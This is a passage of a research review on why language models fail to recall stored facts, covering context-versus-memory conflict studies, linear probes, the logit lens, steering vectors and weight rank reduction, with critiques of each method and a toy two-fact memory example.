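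The three methods are also too mixed to represent retrieval. One comes from a study of knowledge editing, which changes what a model has stored. Another, DRAG, passes evidence from a large model to a small one.

The better results on semantic illusions fit the suggestion that the fact was often missing. But added text could also correct these errors simply by changing the prompt, as the first of the four passages might. Researchers could see how many corrections required the fact itself by checking each text for the answer and reporting results separately for texts with and without it.

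### What decides between passage and memory

A model can also ignore a passage that contains the answer. Researchers usually study this by giving a model a false statement and checking whether the statement overrides what the model has stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models were told, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. The table shows how often they gave the true answer anyway, and how strongly that rate rose with model size.

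| Relation | Average share of answers from memory | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |

Some of the figures are low more because the models lacked the facts or couldn't access them than because they followed the prompt. Without a false statement in the prompt, Pythia models answered between 13% and 53% of all questions correctly, depending on size, and the Qwen3 base models between 28% and 64%. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors, so the false statement had no correct answer to displace. Questions about languages and capitals are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of them correctly.

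The researchers also compared each right answer's score with that of a random wrong answer, with neither answer appearing in the prompt. Every model scored the right answer higher at least 50% of the time for every relation, including relations on which its free recall was near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights favour the right answer, but choosing at random between two answers would also give 50%. The paper states only this lower limit as a number and plots the values for individual models on a graph.

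With 500 questions about book authors, a model choosing at random would usually score between 46% and 54%. A score of 60% would be real evidence of a preference for the right author, and the earlier correction for guessing would suggest that the model had learned roughly 20% of the answers. But the model might prefer the right author only because the name is more common. Scoring the same two names after the title of a different book would test for that.

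Fouilhé and colleagues also ran something close to the four-passage design. They inserted Wikipedia text between the false statement and the question. The text was about the country in the question, the country whose capital the false statement named, or an unrelated country, with the relevant capital removed. Another version used a paragraph about plant cells. In the Pythia models, text about the country of the falsely named capital increased false answers no more than text about an unrelated country did. This shows no sign of an effect specific to the neighbour, but the neighbours were random capitals, not entities that the model tends to confuse. The paper is inconsistent about text on the country in the question, which reduced false answers at nearly all model sizes according to the main results but had no apparent influence according to the appendix.

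The paragraph about plant cells had a much larger effect. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of it raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, it lowered that share by as much as 39 points. The wording of the question mattered even more. With the same facts in its weights, Qwen3-14B gave the true capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country.

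### Strong competitors and a general preference for memory

A model may reject a correct passage because it has an especially strong competing answer in its weights, or because it tends to favour memory in that kind of prompt. Results from newer models show both influences. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false sentence about each of 450 subjects from PopQA. In one condition, each model first answered the question on its own and then saw the false sentence in the next turn. In another, which used 100 of the questions, each model was told to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

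| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The difference between obscure and famous subjects fits the idea that strongly stored facts are harder to override. But although the instruction left the stored facts unchanged, it made a larger difference than fame for all five models. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time after its own answer.

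The wording of the passage can have an equally large effect. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told Qwen2.5-7B false colours for familiar things, such as that grass is purple. The model gave the false colour 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as definite, and 14% of the time when the prompt described it as an unverified rumour. The competing memory of green grass was equally strong in both cases, so the model's rejection of a passage isn't enough by itself to measure how strong the competing memory is.

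Most of these experiments give a model a false passage about something it remembers correctly. Explaining a factual error requires the reverse case, in which the model's own answer is wrong and the passage is correct. Jeripity Venkata came closer by separating out the questions that each model had answered wrongly on its own. In a version that reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence 83% of the time when that answer was wrong and 57% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Wrong answers were therefore no harder to replace than right ones, although the sentence that replaced them was also false. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports that wrong beliefs can keep a model from using correct evidence when a prompt contains conflicting evidence in two languages. The effect appeared when the question was in the language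 in which the model held the wrong belief.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of small models on the same text, but replaced most names with placeholders for one model in each pair. That model learned almost no facts about named entities, so it had few memories to compete with a retrieved passage. If competing facts often kept models from using correct passages, this model should have used them much better. When the search had found the right passage, it scored 89.4, compared with 86.1 for the ordinary model. When the search had missed it, the gap was larger, 62.7 to 54.3, although there was no correct passage for memory to compete with. Competition from memory therefore seems to explain little of the advantage. However, the ordinary model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, so it may have learned few facts strongly enough to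 compete.

The two-fact memory suggests a more direct test. A passage that names Turku has to raise Turku's score enough to overtake Amsterdam. With the painter's fact at strength 3, the required increase is just over 0.2 if the weights store Korvander's birthplace at full strength, and just over 1.2 if they don't store it at all. An error that persists despite the passage may therefore mean that the right answer is missing rather than that the competitor is unusually strong. A general preference for memory would reduce what every passage adds. If it halved the effect, the passage would have to be twice as strong in both cases.

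A researcher could vary the strength of the passage by presenting "Korvander was born in Turku" as a rumour, a plain statement or an established fact. They could then compare people who have famous near-namesakes with people who don't, using the same three wordings and the same instruction for both groups. If the model needs stronger wording for the first group, competing facts about the namesakes are probably responsible. If it needs equally strong wording for both, a general preference for memory is the better explanation. Because a stored fact about the person also raises the score of the right answer, the comparison should include only people whose birthplaces the model has already recalled at a rate well above guessing when given a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

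## Reading and changing internal states

The tests so far use a model's written answers to infer what its weights hold. When the weights are public, researchers can also read the vectors the model computes while producing an answer, or change them and see whether the answer changes. Reading the vectors can reveal a stored fact that a prompt fails to bring out, but researchers need to change them to find out what blocked the fact.

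### Scoring answers the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store more facts than they express. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ranks in the thousand-fact memory were a similar measure.

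This definition works with any scoring method, so the researchers could compare a model's output with its internal states. They used three output scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe, which uses the model's vector for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

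The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade, and left out birthplaces because an answer might name a city or a country. Each model answered each question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check found that 91% to 100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the relation. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list of answers.

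The probe beat all three output scores for every model and every relation. Its average relative lead over the best output score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer, so Llama's small gap means that asking it to do this revealed most of what the probe could detect.

One of the published examples looks a lot like interference. The question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave these scores:

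| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The first score ranks three of them correctly, the second five and the probe all eight. Yet the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group". The word "Volvo" is also in the question, so a method that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly too. The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but this one stayed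 in because it contains only half of it.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no sample was right in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Since 56% of questions had no right sample, the probe ranked the true answer first for about one in eight of those. The totals for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would put the true one first less than 0.5% of the time.

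The probe can score a proposed answer but can't extract one from the model. Using it to choose among the model's own samples raised accuracy only from 21.2%, the rate for the model's ordinary answers, to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to those samples. Similarly, a probe could confirm that Korvander came from Turku only if somebody suggested Turku.

Like a list of options, the suggestion may also help the model by letting it look up the fact in the other direction. The study used only one wording of each question, so a different wording might have produced some of the answers that never appeared.

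### What a probe might learn instead

Anything that separates right answers from wrong ones in the training examples can raise a probe's score. Right answers may sound more plausible or be more common, or the probe may learn facts from its training examples instead of reading them from the model. The *Inside-Out* probe had 4,000 training examples, one right and one wrong answer for each of 2,000 questions, while Llama's and Mistral's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit 4,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only the probe's results on new questions count.

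Gekhman and colleagues tested the probe on new questions. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training. The wrong answers came from the model itself, which made them more plausible than invented ones. They trained the probe on questions the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to compare answers rather than recognise familiar questions. Ranking answers to the same question also helps with this, because the model's familiarity with the question is the same for every answer.

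The probe could still have learned from its training examples simply to prefer well-formed names. The right answers in those examples were the model's most likely outputs, but the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which often produces odd text. The reference answers are well-formed names from a database, while a thousand samples may include many garbled ones, so this preference could rank a reference answer first. The model's own probabilities can't explain the 9%, because they were very low for those answers.

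Several controls would measure how much such shortcuts contribute. The paper reports no tests with shuffled labels or an untrained model.

| Control | What the researcher does | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Gives each answer a random label and keeps it the same in training and testing | The probe still scores well, so it can memorise which answers count as right |
| Unseen entities | Tests the probe only on people and answers absent from its training examples | The score drops |
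| Untrained model | Trains the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights | The score stays well above 0.5, so the words alone help |
| Unknowable entities | Gives invented people the candidate answers of real people with similar names | The probe prefers the real person's answer |
| Borrowed answer | Adds the right answer to some other question | The borrowed answer often comes first |

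The fourth control also gives a baseline. Suppose a probe ranks 80% of pairs correctly for real people but 65% for invented ones. With 65% as the baseline, the earlier correction for guessing would estimate that the model has stored about 43% of the facts, compared with 60% if the baseline were 50%. The invented person compared with Korvander would need a similar mix of Dutch and Finnish associations, since the probe might choose Turku only because the question mentions Finland.

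### Following the answer through the layers

Researchers can also check how strongly the right answer shows up at each layer. The usual tool is the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to show which words would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied three older models. They used the MLP outputs at the last token of the entity's name, where successful lookups gather information about the entity, to rank the words in the vocabulary. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had gathered enough information but failed later, when attention should have extracted the answer. Otherwise, they attributed the error to the model gathering too little information early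 on.

| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors with too little information early on | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors in later extraction | 78% | 70% | 33% |

Finding too little information about the answer in the early layers is consistent with missing knowledge. If the information is there but the model fails to extract it, that is consistent with interference, especially from other facts about the same entity. Both readings have exceptions. If Korvander's name partly retrieves the painter's attributes in the early layers, interference could keep Turku from appearing there at all. The logit lens may also miss information that is present, since Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

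The top-1% rule can make extraction failures look too common. If Llama 2's 32 layers were independent, a random word would reach the top 1% in at least one of them about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers are similar to one another, which lowers that figure, but the right answer is much more plausible than a random word, which raises it. Llama's top 1% contains 320 tokens, and "French" could easily be among them for anyone with a French-sounding name, whether or not the model had stored that person's native language. Running the same test on plausible wrong answers would show how often this happens.

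The researchers then tested whether these components caused the errors. They added random noise to the entity's name until the model shifted towards the right answer, and copied one internal state at a time between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs had the largest effect on the first type of error and late attention on the second.

The noise also affected the two types of error differently. It made the model prefer the right answer to the wrong one in about 55% of attempts for extraction errors, but only 14% for the others. If the model still prefers a wrong answer after noise is added to the name, that answer probably comes from the wording of the question, so many of the errors with little early information may be learned guesses. The 55% is harder to interpret, because the right answer could still beat a single wrong one about half the time if the noise erased everything the model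 had retrieved about the entity.

In extraction errors, the entity was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 to 1.17, measured by the overlap of their input vectors). A strong competitor would produce this pattern, but so would a name that makes the wrong answer an easy guess. The association with the wrong answer was also stronger in the other type of error (0.81 to 0.47). The paper's text says that the model was less certain when it had gathered too little information, but its table shows slightly lower uncertainty for those errors.

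*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) covers only facts that Llama 2 7B got right in one wording and wrong in another. The right answer makes it more likely that the model had stored the fact, although it could be a lucky guess. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

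At its best layer before the final one, the right answer ranked first in 31% of failures and 78% of successes. It ranked in the top five in 57% of failures and 93% of successes. In the Barrow example, "mathematics" didn't gain much probability at any layer. In fewer cases, the right answer rose around the middle of the model and then fell, and the last MLPs tended to lower its score and raise the wrong answer's.

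The second pattern fits interference better, because the model had evidently begun to retrieve the fact. But late layers can also lower an answer's score because the prompt calls for a different kind of reply, as may have happened with Barrow. In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which don't point to a particular competing fact. The first pattern is even less specific to interference. The question may have triggered too little recall of the fact, or other facts may have suppressed it before it became measurable.

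The backup routes described in the first section and the differences between models make it harder to tie a cause to a layer. The right answer could fade at one layer and return through another. The rule Yu and colleagues used would need retesting on each new model.

These internal patterns are more useful for detecting errors than for explaining them. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on how the output word's probability changed across layers, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82% to 88% accuracy in four models. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate errors on known facts from right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a probe trained with one kind of prompt did less than five percentage points worse with the others. The errors therefore share some internal feature, but it could be anything that goes with being wrong, such as a small gap between the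 top two answers.

### Steering towards the right answer

Researchers can test whether a model can access a fact by changing its internal states and asking the question again. In steering, they add a fixed vector to those states while the model answers. Simhi and colleagues calculated the vector by subtracting the model's average state over wrong answers from its average state over right ones. They added it to the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

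*HACK* used steering to check its labels, comparing errors on facts that a model had given consistently under another prompt with errors on facts that it had never given. On TriviaQA, steering corrected about 13% to 21% of the first group and 5% to 7% of the second. The difference appeared in all three models and with all four kinds of prompt.

| Model, with realistic prompts | Errors corrected, known facts | Errors corrected, other facts |
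|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5% | 6.3% |

The same vector goes into every question in a group, so it can't contain their answers, and any correction must use something already in the weights. This is good evidence that the model can still recall some of the known facts. For the others, the 5% to 7% could be facts that the original six attempts missed, or lucky guesses.

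The researchers go further and treat steering as a test of whether the model has stored a fact, assuming that steering can only work if it has. But steering could also correct an answer by changing the model's guess. Even in the best case, steering left about four in five known facts uncorrected, so its failure on a particular question is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

The researchers also used a different vector for each group, one calculated from errors on known facts and the other from errors on unknown facts. The second vector may mostly reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Applying both vectors to both groups would show how much the choice of vector matters, and applying random vectors of the same length would show how many errors disappear after any disturbance of that size.

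Steering can show that the model has access to a fact, but not what blocked that access. The errors on known facts appeared when the researchers changed the prompt, so a vector that partly cancels the new prompt's effect would correct them even if no competing fact was involved. In the two-fact memory, steering could make Turku the answer either by strengthening the question's match with Korvander's key or by weakening its match with the painter's key. Both changes would produce the same corrected answer.

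### Removing part of a weight matrix

Another method changes the model's weights. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size, keeps the largest and deletes the rest. They used 20% of the questions to choose the best matrix, layer and amount of deletion, then tested that choice on the remaining 80%.

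On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, this deletion raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% with no further training. Changing several layers raised it to about 29%. The gain was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, from 35.6% to 37.6%. The gains came mainly from changing the later MLPs, and the largest were on facts whose entity and answer rarely appeared together in GPT-J's training text. Once deletion had corrected an answer, deleting more kept it correct. GPT-J became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

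Before the change, GPT-J usually got these questions wrong by predicting a common word such as "the" or "of". To find out what the deleted components contained, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those components in the matrix. It then produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, which lead the model to predict a common word, and that removing the weaker components would remove the conflict.

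Although this sounds like interference, LASER would make Korvander's error worse in the two-fact memory. The painter's fact is three times as strong as the other, so it makes up most of the largest component. Deleting the smaller component lowers Turku's score from 1 to about 0.19 and raises Amsterdam's from 1.2 to about 1.32. If LASER's gains come from removing interference, they probably come from removing many weak contributions, since a strong neighbour would mostly survive in the components that LASER keeps.

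Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer the simpler explanation that the deleted part often stores common word pairings, such as "in" followed by "the". They trained a two-layer transformer to repeat a particular word from earlier in the text, but half the time the training text had a fixed filler word in its place. The full model predicted the filler about half the time. Without its second MLP, it gave the right word with a probability of about 0.98. They also proved a version of this result for a linear associative memory with two facts and a filler. With its weakest component deleted, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 as training continues, while the full memory keeps predicting the filler as often as it appeared in the training data.

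The same thing happened in Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". Rank reduction cut the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. The original model had continued with "the north of Spain", so it also named the right country, but later in the sentence. Changing the prompt to "Madrid is located in the country of" also produced "Spain".

Sharma and colleagues scored CounterFact by the next token alone, so GPT-J could have lost points for writing "the" first even when it could recall the fact. Removing that habit would also let guesses come first, and some would be right. For example, one question asks for Danielle Darrieux's native language, which a model could guess from her name. The increase from 13% to 24% therefore doesn't measure how many facts GPT-J had failed to recall because of competing facts. A closer measure would count only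 the questions where the original model named a specific wrong entity.

The benefit is also less clear in newer models. On mathematical word problems, Chen and colleagues found that rank reduction raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56% to 66% with one worked example in the prompt. With the standard eight examples, it lowered accuracy slightly for Phi-3 and by about two points for Llama 3.1 8B. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another run on GPT-J, using 500 questions and a different layer, but gives no score for the unmodified model on the same questions.

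### Suppressing one named competitor

Steering and rank reduction both change a lot at once. So to show that the painter's fact interfered with recall of Korvander's birthplace, a researcher has to suppress that fact alone and check whether the model then answers Turku. The researcher should choose the competitor from the kind of ranked list of neighbours described earlier.

The most direct method is to delete the painter's birthplace from the weights, as in the first worked example, but a partial deletion gives more information. In the two-fact memory, with Korvander's fact at full strength, the memory returns Turku once the painter's fact has lost just over a sixth of its strength. If Korvander's fact has half strength, the painter's has to lose more than 58%. The size of the cut needed is therefore a rough measure of how firmly the model stored the right answer.

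Deleting a single fact from a real model is difficult, and training the model to give a different answer isn't the same as deleting the fact. Suppose the researcher replaces the painter's birthplace with Oslo. The names still overlap, so Oslo now scores 1.2 for Korvander and beats Turku. If the model then gives Oslo as Korvander's birthplace, the wrong answer about her must depend on the fact about the painter. This shows where the error comes from, but not whether the weights hold Turku as her birthplace.

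It may be easier to remove the painter's direction from the vector for Korvander's question without changing the weights. In the two-fact memory, this lowers Amsterdam's score to 0 but also lowers Turku's to 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. With an overlap of 0.9, Turku's score would fall to 0.19. The closest neighbours are the most likely to interfere, but removing their directions also lowers the correct answer's score the most.

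Blocking the word "Amsterdam" in the output is much easier but less informative. If the model has stored Turku, that could then become its top answer whether "Amsterdam" had come from the painter or from a guess based on the name. The table gives the model's expected answer for each of these methods, and for deleting the birthplace of an unrelated painter, also from Amsterdam, whose name doesn't resemble Korvander's.

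| Change | Turku stored, painter ahead | Turku stored, guess ahead | Turku missing, painter ahead | Turku missing, guess ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the painter's birthplace | Turku | Amsterdam | Another wrong town | Amsterdam |
| Delete the unrelated painter's birthplace | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| Block the word "Amsterdam" | Turku | Turku or another Dutch town | Another wrong town | Another Dutch town |

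Only the first column of the table shows interference with a stored fact. To recognise it, the researcher also needs to check that the model no longer gives the painter's own birthplace and that its answers about unrelated people haven't changed. Some town has to come first after the deletion, so Turku could do so by chance. The researcher could estimate how often that happens by repeating the procedure with invented people, each with an assigned birthplace and an equally close famous neighbour. If the model has stored Korvander's birthplace, Turku should come first for him more often than the assigned towns do for the invented people.

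The Volvo bus would make a good first case because its likely competitor is already known. A researcher could suppress the link between the B58 engine and BMW in Gemma, and do the same for another BMW engine as a control. If "Volvo" became Gemma's top answer only when the B58 link was suppressed, that link had been blocking the right answer. This test would not show whether Gemma had stored the bus's manufacturer or read it from the question. Asking who makes invented Volvo buses, with codes that no engine shares, would show how often the name alone is enough for Gemma to answer "Volvo".
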